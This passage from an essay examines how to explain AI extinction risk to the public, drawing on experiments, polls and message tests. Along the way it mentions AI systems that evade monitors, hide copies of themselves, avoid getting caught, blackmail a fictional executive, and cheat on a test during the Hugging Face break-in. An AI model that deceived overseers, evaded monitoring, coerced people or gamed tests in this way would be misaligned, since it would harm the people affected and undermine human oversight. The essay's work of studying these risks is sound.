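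This reasoning is sometimes sound. Anyone who knows the odds of roulette can predict that a gambler who plays every night for years will be ruined, even without knowing which spins will do it. But those odds come from the design of the wheel and millions of earlier spins. There is no such record for superhuman AI, so the claim that nearly all pathways end badly needs its own argument. Repeating it won't persuade sceptics, because it is the claim they dispute.

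Russell's comparison does show that being unable to imagine how AI could cause a catastrophe doesn't prove that AI is safe. A chimpanzee that had never seen a gun would be wrong to conclude that humans were harmless. But people are just as often unable to imagine a route to harm when there is no danger. Telling general readers that they couldn't understand how the harm would happen gives them nothing they can check.

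### One story or a list?

Some simple arithmetic shows why a convincing story and a probable one can be so different. Suppose a scenario has five steps and needs all of them, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have. The chance of the whole sequence is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%

Every step looks likely, yet the scenario as a whole will probably not happen. Now suppose that there are ten separate pathways to catastrophe, that each has only a 3% chance, and that none affects any other. The chance that at least one of them happens is

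1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

A reader who looked at any one of these pathways would rightly call it far-fetched, and could easily miss that the ten together are nearly as dangerous as the convincing story.

The list also holds up better under criticism. If a critic shows that one step of the story has a 20% chance instead of 80%, the scenario falls from 33% to about 8%. If the critic refutes one of the ten pathways, the total falls only from 26% to 24%. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have good reason to want a hundred stories, provided the stories are different enough.

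That condition is hard to meet, because real pathways to catastrophe share causes. Suppose all ten need an AI that can evade its monitors. There is a 10% chance that anyone builds one, and if someone does, each pathway has a 30% chance of happening. Each still has a 3% chance overall, as before. But the chance that at least one happens is now slightly under 10%, because there is a 90% chance that nobody builds the AI and none of the pathways can start. Archer's doubt about killing everyone would likewise lower the probability of all ten extinction routes at once.

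If we don't know how the pathways depend on one another, we can say only that the total risk lies between 3% (if they always happen together) and 30% (if no two ever do). A long list of dangers can therefore exaggerate the risk just as a vivid story can, especially if half the items are the same danger under different names.

A story can also be more likely than it looks because its steps depend on one another. An AI clever enough to escape its developer is probably clever enough to earn money and hide copies of itself. If the first step has an 80% chance and each of the next four has a 95% chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence has a 65% chance. A sceptic who ignores this dependence can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into more steps. Multiplying ten steps at 80% each gives only 11%, which is too low if five of them would follow almost automatically from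 the others.

A public explanation probably works best if it describes one pathway in full and gives other ways to complete its hardest step. For example, an AI that needs a means of killing many people might make a virus, trick a government into a nuclear launch or shut down the power supply. If each method independently had a 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 78%. A reader who doubted that the virus would work could then see that the other methods still posed a risk.

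## What have experiments found about abstract and vivid explanations?

In experiments, vivid accounts of AI dangers have worried people slightly more than dry accounts of the same dangers. Researchers know much less about which kind people understand better, because most studies only asked readers how worried they were or how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

Those answers measure persuasion. To find out whether an explanation has informed anyone, a researcher has to ask questions with right and wrong answers, such as why an AI might resist its developers or which step in a pathway is the least certain. A frightening falsehood could do very well on measures of persuasion, but people who believed it would get these questions wrong.

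### One victim or thousands?

The closest thing to a clean comparison is *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, which began as an honours thesis by Tabi Ward. Ward and colleagues wrote short stories about several AI dangers, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had one version that followed a single victim and another that described the scale of the problem with statistics. The 1,794 participants were members of the public in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

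Concern rose after every story, but it rose more after stories about a single victim than after statistical versions. The statistical versions scored 0.06 points lower on the concern scale (b = −0.06). If the two versions worked equally well, a gap at least that large would occur by chance only about 1.6% of the time. The effect is probably real but tiny. On a five-point scale, it would be 1.5% of the range.

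Readers also rated how vivid the story was and how controllable the danger seemed. Ward and colleagues then used a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that runs through some other measured variable and the part left over:

total effect (−0.06) = effect through vividness (−0.04) + remainder (−0.02)

By these figures, vividness accounts for about two-thirds of the effect and perceived control for almost none. Ward and colleagues concluded that vividness fully explained the difference, because the remainder was not statistically significant. That goes a bit too far, since a non-significant result doesn't show that the remaining third is zero. Readers' concern could also have raised their ratings of vividness, since a story that frightens someone probably seems more vivid to them afterwards.

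According to a caption in the post, readers found the single-victim stories less vivid, which contradicts the main text. The results support the main text. Switching from one victim to statistics lowered concern through its effect on vividness, which makes sense only if the statistical versions were less vivid or if vivid stories reduce concern. The caption also labels the two versions 0 and 1, while the analysis labels them 1 and 2, so a labelling mistake seems the most likely explanation. Ward and colleagues have put their data online, so anyone can check.

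The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was the only invented story; the others came from news reports. This is mildly encouraging for people who write about catastrophes that haven't happened yet. But it is only one story, and a nerve agent is more alarming than faulty facial recognition whether or not the attack took place. A fair test would compare a real story and an invented one about the same danger.

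### How solid is the identifiable-victim effect?

Ward and colleagues were extending an old finding about charity called the identifiable-victim effect, which is people's tendency to give more help to one particular person than to a large, anonymous group with the same need. The effect is hard to study because a named victim usually comes with a face, an age and a sad history, and donors may be responding to those details. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) avoided this problem by settling who the victim was without telling participants anything about the person, and found that people still cared more about a specific victim.

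Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, then taught donors about the inconsistency, but the donors gave less to the single victim and no more to the many victims.

More recent evidence is much weaker. *The identifiable victim effect*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies, put the average correlation at r = .05, so identifying the victim explains about a quarter of 1% of the variation in people's responses. The effect was reliable mainly under narrow conditions, such as when people saw a photograph of one poor child who was not to blame for being poor. In 2024, two attempts to repeat classic experiments failed. Maier and colleagues repeated the study by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic and found an effect of zero, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim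 Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) tested 2,003 Americans and found no difference in willingness to contribute between a single identified victim and a single unidentified one, according to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*.

The AI result fits this record fairly well. A p-value of .016 in a sample of 1,794 corresponds to a correlation of roughly .06, almost the same as the average in the meta-analysis. The failed replications don't refute the result, because they measured donations rather than worry about a risk. Still, replacing a statistic with a named victim will probably change few minds. The rise in concern after every story may matter more, but the study had no control group that read about something harmless, so some of that rise could come from answering the same questions twice.

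### Stories, analogies and explanations

Most people who write about AI risk have to decide whether to tell a story, draw an analogy, explain the mechanism or cite worried experts, which is a bigger choice than whether to name the victim. Wilson compared one example of each approach in a pilot study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Participants spent about three minutes on the material.

- The first reading reported experts' warnings.
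- The second explained why an AI that takes its goals literally might seek computing power, or try to stop people from switching it off.
- The third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, but can't tell an honest candidate from a schemer.
- The fourth was a story in which companies train away each visible misdeed, AI systems learn to avoid getting caught, and people gradually lose the ability to take back control.

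Wilson tested four readings on 100 Americans, 25 for each reading. Twenty of the participants were friends and family. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. The story had the highest average score for increased concern, 1.88, and the explanation of literal goals had the lowest, 1.24. Advocates of storytelling would predict this pattern, but differences that large between the four readings would arise by chance about 18% of the time.

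The 79% is hard to interpret because Wilson didn't measure participants' concern before they read the warning. Participants said afterward whether it had made them more worried, and some may have said yes to be polite. No comparison group read an unrelated text, so we can't tell how many people would have said yes anyway.

Wilson also misreads one of the statistics, which matters because it makes the readings look more powerful than the study can show. The post gives an effect size, Cohen's f, of 0.228 and takes it as evidence that the material had a moderate impact on concern. But this f comes from the test for differences between the four readings:

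f = √(F × 3/96) = √(1.67 × 3/96) ≈ 0.228

Here F is the result of that test, 3 is the number of readings minus one, and 96 is the number of participants minus the number of readings. The formula measures how much the readings differ from one another, and would give zero if all four had frightened people equally. If the true difference is as large as 0.228, an experiment would need a little over 200 people for a good chance of detecting it, about twice as many as Wilson had.

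Experts seem to be harder to move. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and randomly gave each of them one of four texts:

- a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher;
- an argument by Stuart Russell;
- an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies;
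- a magazine article on AI that didn't mention extinction.

Concern rose slightly, but Field found no significant effect from any of the texts. Readers thought Russell's argument was the most plausible. One participant dismissed a reading as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", which suggests that a vivid style can make some people trust a writer less. Only 87 participants got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the study could have missed all but a large effect. Its results are also a poor guide to how the public would react, because most of these readers already had firm opinions.

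### Making it personal

A vivid story can still seem to be about somebody else. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people write about a possible event in their own lives. Participants answer questions about their circumstances, and the system drafts an opening. They then continue the story for about six minutes while the system suggests the next few words. The two experiments concerned cuts to American science funding (1,007 people) and cyberattacks on satellites (894 people), not AI risk.

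In both experiments, one comparison group read a story by an expert on the same issue, and another used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the advantage of the personal story in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt | irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
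| Support for the policy | expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy | irrelevant writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

An advantage of 0.36 means that the average person who wrote a personal story felt closer to the risk than roughly 64% of those who read the expert's story. The effect on closeness was almost identical for AI and satellites, but the effect on policy differed, even though the method was the same. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less politically divisive. AI may be becoming more divisive now that politicians are campaigning on it.

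The two groups in the science experiment differed in more than whether the story was personal. Participants in the personal group wrote about an imagined 14-month wait to see a specialist, while the others read an expert's story about a girl whose cancer a new therapy had cured. A long wait and a successful cure are also different arguments for funding science. The result does suggest that mentioning a local hospital or a reader's own job could make an AI scenario feel less remote, but whether readers would then favour any particular AI policy is unknown.

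Ashkinaze and colleagues found that feeling close to the risk was linked to policy support. They warn that this doesn't prove closeness causes support, because they didn't assign people to feel close. The same warning applies to Ward and colleagues' result on vividness.

### When readers hear the other side

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the largest. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read either one of AI Impacts' ten arguments for the danger or a control argument, and then estimated the chance again.

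In the first poll, each argument came with a few counterarguments. Afterwards, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them. Many of those who lowered their estimates said they had found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts removed the counterarguments from the largest poll, in which 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

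Even that small rise could be chance. Of the 500 people, about 100 moved up and 75 moved down. If each of them had been equally likely to move either way, a gap at least that wide would appear about 7% of the time. The drop in the first poll is less likely to be chance, despite the small numbers. But the polls took place one after another, and AI Impacts didn't randomly assign people to see counterarguments, so something else may have differed between the groups.

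*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) found a different reaction in a live audience at Harvard. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk there on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections gathered from colleagues and from people in AI safety, before the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people surveyed both before and after the event, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Estimates changed more among people who knew less about the subject.

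| Previous familiarity | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | none | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | none | 20% | −4 points |

The difference may have arisen because Soares could answer the objections, while the counterarguments in the poll went unanswered. A reader of AI Impacts' post suggested following each counterargument with a reply, which would be an easy way to test this idea.

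The audiences were also very different. People who attend an evening event about a book with that title are not typical, and their average estimate was about 50% before anyone spoke. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. About 180 people attended, and 40 filled in the first survey but not the second. If the unconvinced tended to leave early, the average change is too high.

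The figures for newcomers may also be skewed, because attendees rated their previous familiarity only after the event. Someone shaken by the talk might well decide in hindsight that they had known very little, which would place the people whose views changed most among the newcomers. The "expert" row rests on two people who changed their minds.

Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection, the small groups and the social pressure to agree with a speaker one has just heard. They had no comparison audience at a different talk. Their findings also call for some caution because both took part in the event and one was promoting his own book, though they published enough detail for readers to see most of the weaknesses.

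### An argument that failed, or informed?

Of AI Impacts' ten arguments, the appeal to expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates, which is surprising because campaigners use it often. A reader of the post offered a plausible explanation. The argument said experts put the chance of extinction at, for example, 5%, while participants' own estimates averaged 24%, so anyone who started well above the experts' figure had a reason to lower their estimate.

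If that is right, the argument failed to persuade readers but still informed them. Someone who believes that experts expect doom, then learns that many of them put the chance at about one in twenty and lowers their own estimate, is better informed. A study that counts only higher estimates as success would count this as a failure, yet it would count a message as a success if it raised someone's estimate from 50% to 90% because of a mistake.

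The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human activities getting out of control: people using AI to create a future others would hate, dangerous new tools, and events moving too fast. Arguments about AI as a new kind of agent ranked lower. This ranking might help someone choose where to begin an explanation, but only about 45 people in the main poll read each argument, so a larger poll could easily produce a different order.

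AI Impacts' control argument is the best reason to distrust ratings of how compelling a message is. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but gave reasons only to think that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It was the third worst at raising participants' estimates of the risk, as a control should be, yet they rated it the third most compelling. One participant rated an argument four out of five for being compelling but cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

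How people entered their answers also made a big difference. Those who chose from buttons gave much lower estimates than the rest before reading anything, perhaps because two of the buttons covered chances below 5%. Those who used a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, since it is hard to hit the same spot twice. These are serious problems because the argument itself moves the average by only 1.3 points.

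### Readers of the Center for AI Safety's text

One experiment used the Center for AI Safety's overview, but only in a side test. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", changes public perceptions of it. They randomly assigned 718 people to read ordinary articles about AI written in either human or mechanical terms, and the wording made no substantial difference. To check that reading could change opinions at all, they gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of seven or eight pages. It combined the Center's short account of rogue AI, a news story about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and Anthropic's report of an experiment in which an AI model blackmailed a fictional executive.

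The table shows the average change on five-point scales. The right-hand column gives the range across the four packets of ordinary articles.

| Opinion | "Doomsday" packet | Ordinary articles |
|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Testing can make AI safe | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| People may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

The first result is the clearest, because participants answered the same question before and after. If Ward and colleagues used a scale of similar length, the effect is many times larger than the difference they found between describing one victim and giving statistics. This makes sense, because several pages of warnings should have more effect than a change of style in one short story. Hou and colleagues similarly conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its language.

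The questions about losing control changed after the reading, which may explain why the last row shows less fear even among people who had read about rogue AI. Beforehand, participants considered mild statements, such as that people may rely too much on AI. Afterwards they considered stronger ones, including that people may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, but least among those who had read the warnings. This hints that the packet increased fear of losing control, or at least kept it from falling so far. Hou and colleagues tested only the change within the "Doomsday" group, and the result was inconclusive.

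The study's design cannot show which of the three texts produced the result. The Center's account explains general ideas such as goal drift and proxy gaming, while the blackmail report has a named model, a threat and a five o'clock deadline. The result could therefore be used to support either abstract or vivid explanations.

### Did anyone understand it?

Hou and colleagues also came closest to testing understanding. After each text, participants answered three multiple-choice questions without being able to look back. One asked what goal drift meant, and another how an AI might seek power. Of the 100 people who received the "Doomsday" packet, at least 97 got seven or more of the nine questions right. None of those 97 had a degree in computing or had taken a course on AI, so ordinary adults can evidently follow the Center's prose for a few minutes.

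The quiz was easy, though. One of the wrong options for the question about goal drift was that an AI runs out of memory. Hou and colleagues used the scores only to exclude people who hadn't read carefully, which is a sensible use for such questions. But someone could pass by recognising definitions and still not know how a drifting goal might lead to anyone's death.

AI Impacts asked participants whether they understood the argument they had read, but the published summary doesn't report their answers. Those answers would be of limited use anyway, because people who misunderstand something usually don't know it.

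A commenter on the forum version of Ward and colleagues' post objected that concern may be a reasonable stand-in for success if people have also understood something true about the world, but is otherwise a bad thing to aim for. The reply conceded that the study had been imprecise about its outcome. Ward and colleagues had already noted that vividness can go too far and said that they weren't judging whether more concern was good.

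### What the studies couldn't compare

None of these studies presented the same danger to some people as a category with a short definition and to others as a scenario. Ward and colleagues came closest, but both of their versions were stories. Wilson's readings differed in the danger they described as well as in style. Much larger experiments at the University of Zurich, with more than 10,000 people, compared headlines about catastrophe with headlines about present threats and benefits, according to Neuroscience News. Those experiments varied the subject of the message, while the dispute over abstraction is about how to explain the same subject.

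An experiment could use two passages from Hendrycks and colleagues' overview, which describes automated retaliation first in general terms and then in the story "Automated Warfare". Researchers would need to edit the passages so that they have the same length and present the same facts. Otherwise, readers of the longer one might learn more simply because it contained more information.

If the true effect is about as small as the one Ward and colleagues found, an experiment with two groups would need roughly 2,400 readers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Effects on understanding might be easier to detect, since a category and a scenario could well differ more in what they teach readers than in how much they frighten them.

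The studies of AI warnings also measured the warnings' effects on the same day, and those effects will probably fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up with 2,782 people five to ten months after a conversation meant to change their attitudes on some issue. About 14% of the original effect remained when an AI had done the persuading, while the effect was no longer detectable when a person had. If the six-point rise at Harvard faded as much as the AI's effect did, less than one point would be left by the following winter. People might remember an explanation for longer than they stayed worried, but a follow-up that asked only about their worry couldn't show whether they did.

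## Should public messages lead with extinction or with present-day harms?

Messages about jobs and children seem better than warnings of extinction at getting people to sign petitions or write to politicians. But someone who hears only about jobs learns nothing about catastrophic risk, and by the autumn of 2026 most Americans said they were worried about human survival anyway. The best opening therefore depends on whether the message is meant to prompt political action or to explain catastrophic risk.

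### One sentence about extinction

The most general warning, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, is a single sentence. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When the statement came out in May 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

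The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on AI risk doesn't explain how AI could cause extinction, when it might happen or how to prevent it. The Center kept the statement short because people found it hard to voice worries about the gravest risks, and it wanted to show how many experts shared them. A longer statement would probably have drawn fewer signatures, since people who agree that a danger exists often disagree about how it would unfold.

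According to *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans who read the statement agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample the same question and sorted the reasons given by the 31% who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | One respondent's words |
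|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | "It's not nuclear war bad" |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% | the risk "is overblown" |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% | "It is unlikely to happen anytime soon" |
| People will stay in control | 9% | "AI will always rely on humans" |
| AI brings benefits | 9% | "AI technology should be embraced" |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5% | AIs "don't experience actual emotion" |
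| It is science fiction | 3% | people watch "too many sci fi movies" |

The largest group, about 11% of the sample, often disputed the comparison with nuclear war more than the danger of AI. Some of them might have agreed with a sentence that didn't mention nuclear war. Only about 7% of the sample said outright that AI wouldn't cause extinction.

A story about an AI escaping control would answer only some of these objections. It might help the respondent who couldn't see why people wouldn't just shut the computer off, but it would do little for the one who pointed out that 39 years had passed since their 1984 research paper on how AI would destroy humanity. That person needs a reason to prepare now, such as evidence that preparing will take a long time.

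People can also agree with a statement about a danger without having that danger in mind. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, without suggesting any. Climate change came up in 58% of answers and nuclear or similar weapons in 42%, but AI in only 9%. In a 2023 American survey by the same organisation, quoted in *Effective AI Outreach*, 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years. That is compatible with 59% support for making the risk a priority, since people can want protection against a disaster they don't expect.

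### The case for jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that years of extinction warnings have failed to produce a public movement. They take the risk seriously and want laws that would reduce it, but they think campaigners should start elsewhere, for three psychological reasons:

- People avoid reminders of their own death, and cling harder to their existing beliefs when they get one.
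- People underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years, but someone who extends the first six months in a straight line will expect it to grow elevenfold. Scenarios such as *AI 2027* therefore feel unrealistic.
- People engage most with information that relates to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct experimental evidence of these effects in warnings about AI. The first reason also fits their own examples badly. The stories they credit with arousing the most public interest were about suicides linked to chatbots, including those of two teenagers. They also praise *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, for mobilising the public. Both subjects involve death. They attribute the film's success to many viewers' memories of the bombed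 cities of the Second World War, which is the third reason again. If personal connection matters most, a warning about catastrophe could also work if it started from something readers knew.

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones that made them most and least want to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

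Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, and people more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and extinction as the worst. Extinction came last overall, though it was fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

### What a best-worst test can show

The attraction of this method is that it forces a choice. Many people will happily rate every message four out of five, which doesn't tell a campaigner which one to print. The simplest way to score a best-worst test is

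score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

Each participant saw 60 messages, counting repeats, so each of the 18 messages appeared about three times per person and roughly 3,500 times overall, which is more than enough to rank them reliably.

But the ranking can't show whether a message changes anyone's mind. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores average about zero however good or bad the messages are. Suppose all 18 messages would work, and the jobs message would get 25 of every 100 readers to sign a petition while the extinction message, the weakest, would get 20. Readers who judged this correctly would still rank extinction last, just as they would if it got nobody to sign.

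Participants were also predicting their own behaviour, which people do poorly. The high ratings for AI Impacts' argument about music production are a reason not to take such judgements at face value.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that concrete messages work better than abstract ones. But their themes also differ in subject, and losing a job is a familiar fear with or without AI. To separate the effects of subject and concreteness, researchers would need an abstract message about jobs ("AI may disrupt labour markets") and a concrete one about extinction, in which an AI system evades its monitors and tricks a laboratory into making a virus. That scenario would hardly fit in one sentence, and all 18 messages were of similar length, with 14 words in the one about an AI therapist. The therapist message was a first-person story, and it did badly enough to lower the average for mental health,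 so a personal voice didn't guarantee success.

Some present-day harms did worse than a catastrophic one. Weapons of mass destruction, which could kill millions, did better than inequality and mental health. Extinction may have done badly partly because people find it less believable than other catastrophes. That would fit the responses of people who told Rethink Priorities that they rejected the idea of extinction but worried about other harms from AI.

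In March 2026, Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, ran a British trial that avoids part of the ranking problem. It randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms, then measured their willingness to act. According to the forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, environmental harm scored 100 on the index, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The index seems to set the highest-scoring topic at 100, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers acted, or that the extinction message had no effect.

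Extinction came last in both the American and British results, which were obtained by different methods. This is reasonably good evidence that it was a weak call to action at the time. The results were less consistent on what should replace it. Jobs came first in the American test, but in Britain they came well behind the environment, a theme the American test did not include.

The same post compares PauseAI's largest protest against extinction risk, which drew about 300 people in London, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which got more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is unfair, because signing a petition takes far less time than joining a march. The petition also had a local target, which people were able to defeat.

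### Do extinction warnings distract people?

Some critics object to extinction warnings, even effective ones, because the warnings might draw attention away from harms AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to these critics, quotes a *Nature* editorial that dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" as not constructive.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the large Zurich experiments, which tested the claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some groups read five headlines with short introductions, all about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, depending on the group. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

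The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings. The later result comes from the third and largest experiment, which repeated questions from the first two.

| What people rated | Scale | First result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 (not significant) |
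| How likely immediate harms are | 1–10 | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| How large their impact would be | 1–10 | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, three or four would normally pass the 5% threshold by luck, so "significant" here means significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

Only the first result in the last row suggests that hearing about extinction distracts people from present harms, and that effect disappeared in the larger experiment. There is even a hint in the second row that hearing about extinction makes people a little more worried about present harms. Across all the groups, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

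Extinction headlines probably don't make individuals care less about bias or lost jobs, but the critics' complaint is partly about institutions. A person can rate several dangers as serious on a questionnaire, while parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited space, so attention to one danger can leave less for the others. To test for this, researchers would have to count hearings, grants and column inches.

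Many people worried about extinction think that work on that risk and work on present-day harms help each other. One LessWrong reply is titled *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Hendrycks called on governments and industry to confront the threat to human existence while also dealing with misinformation and other immediate risks. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, PauseAI's British branch has marched in equal numbers with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with existing harms.

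### Concern in the autumn of 2026

In 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues found no strong evidence that concern about existential risks was growing. They reported that the share of people worried about losing control of AI was steady at around 60%. By contrast, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a fall from 67% to 36% in two years. Both appear to rely on the same five-country survey by the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, so the trend was uncertain even then.

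Newer polls have made the claim out of date, at least in the United States. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival and another 35% were somewhat concerned. The poll had 1,202 respondents, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026). In another September poll, covered in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

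A rise from 60% to 73% between different pollsters' surveys may partly reflect differences in wording. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* is better evidence of change because it compares the company's own results over time. Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals, while it went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. A campaigner who sees only the national average could miss that liberals account for nearly all the growth.

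These polls measure worry, and a person can be very concerned about human survival and do nothing about it, so the claim that extinction warnings don't get people to act could still be true. Early in 2026, AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance to American voters, though it had risen more than any other issue in a year, according to Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*. The polls also don't show what caused the worry, which might have been the experts' warnings, Coxon's resignation, the Hugging Face break-in or three more years of using chatbots.

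The Quinnipiac University Poll also found that 52% of respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. Catastrophic misuse, such as a terrorist getting help from a chatbot, may therefore be a useful message that both camps tend to overlook. It is a grave danger caused by people, so readers don't have to believe that machines will act on their own.

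A smaller result from Blue Rose Research is a reason to be careful with polls about worry. In March 2026, 52% of Americans were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year, but 56% were concerned that this would happen because of AI. This looks like the conjunction fallacy again, with the named cause making the event feel more real.

### A real incident instead of famous names

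Endorsements from company leaders gave the 2023 statement much of its force, but they can also put people off. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes two rounds of tests in July and August 2026. Groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women heard scripts about AI risk and gave their reactions on dials.

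The July script said that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For August, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that talk of catastrophic risks no longer seemed like far-fetched scaremongering.

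Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This may help explain why the first script failed, since it quoted those leaders to persuade people that AI is dangerous.

The improvement is interesting but uncertain. Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or name a sponsor, and it didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts. Between rounds, it also added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with the argument that AI is dehumanizing. Any of these changes could have helped, and so could news from the two weeks between rounds.

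It is also easier to persuade people with the incident than to inform them. The incident reminded participants of *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so an honest script would have to add that the agents were cheating on a test and that nobody died.

Engagious recommends an order that avoids choosing between the two kinds of message:

1. Start with current problems, such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children.
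2. Move on to an emerging problem, the Hugging Face break-in.
3. Introduce future catastrophes, caused by people or by AI itself.
4. Finish with specific measures, such as government testing, incident reports and a way to switch AI off in a crisis.

Engagious doesn't report trying the steps in any other order, so this order remains a guess, though it sounds sensible because each step makes the next less strange. The July groups supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaigner who wants only those policies may not need step 3. That step matters to someone who wants people to know why a switch might be needed, or who wants measures that today's harms wouldn't justify.

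### Choosing a message because it works

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng objects to organisations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". He respects people who sincerely believe that AI may cause extinction, though he strongly disagrees with them. His example of such a survey is a large British study, apparently by Social Change Lab, which had sought funding on Manifund under the title *How to mobilize people on AI risk*.

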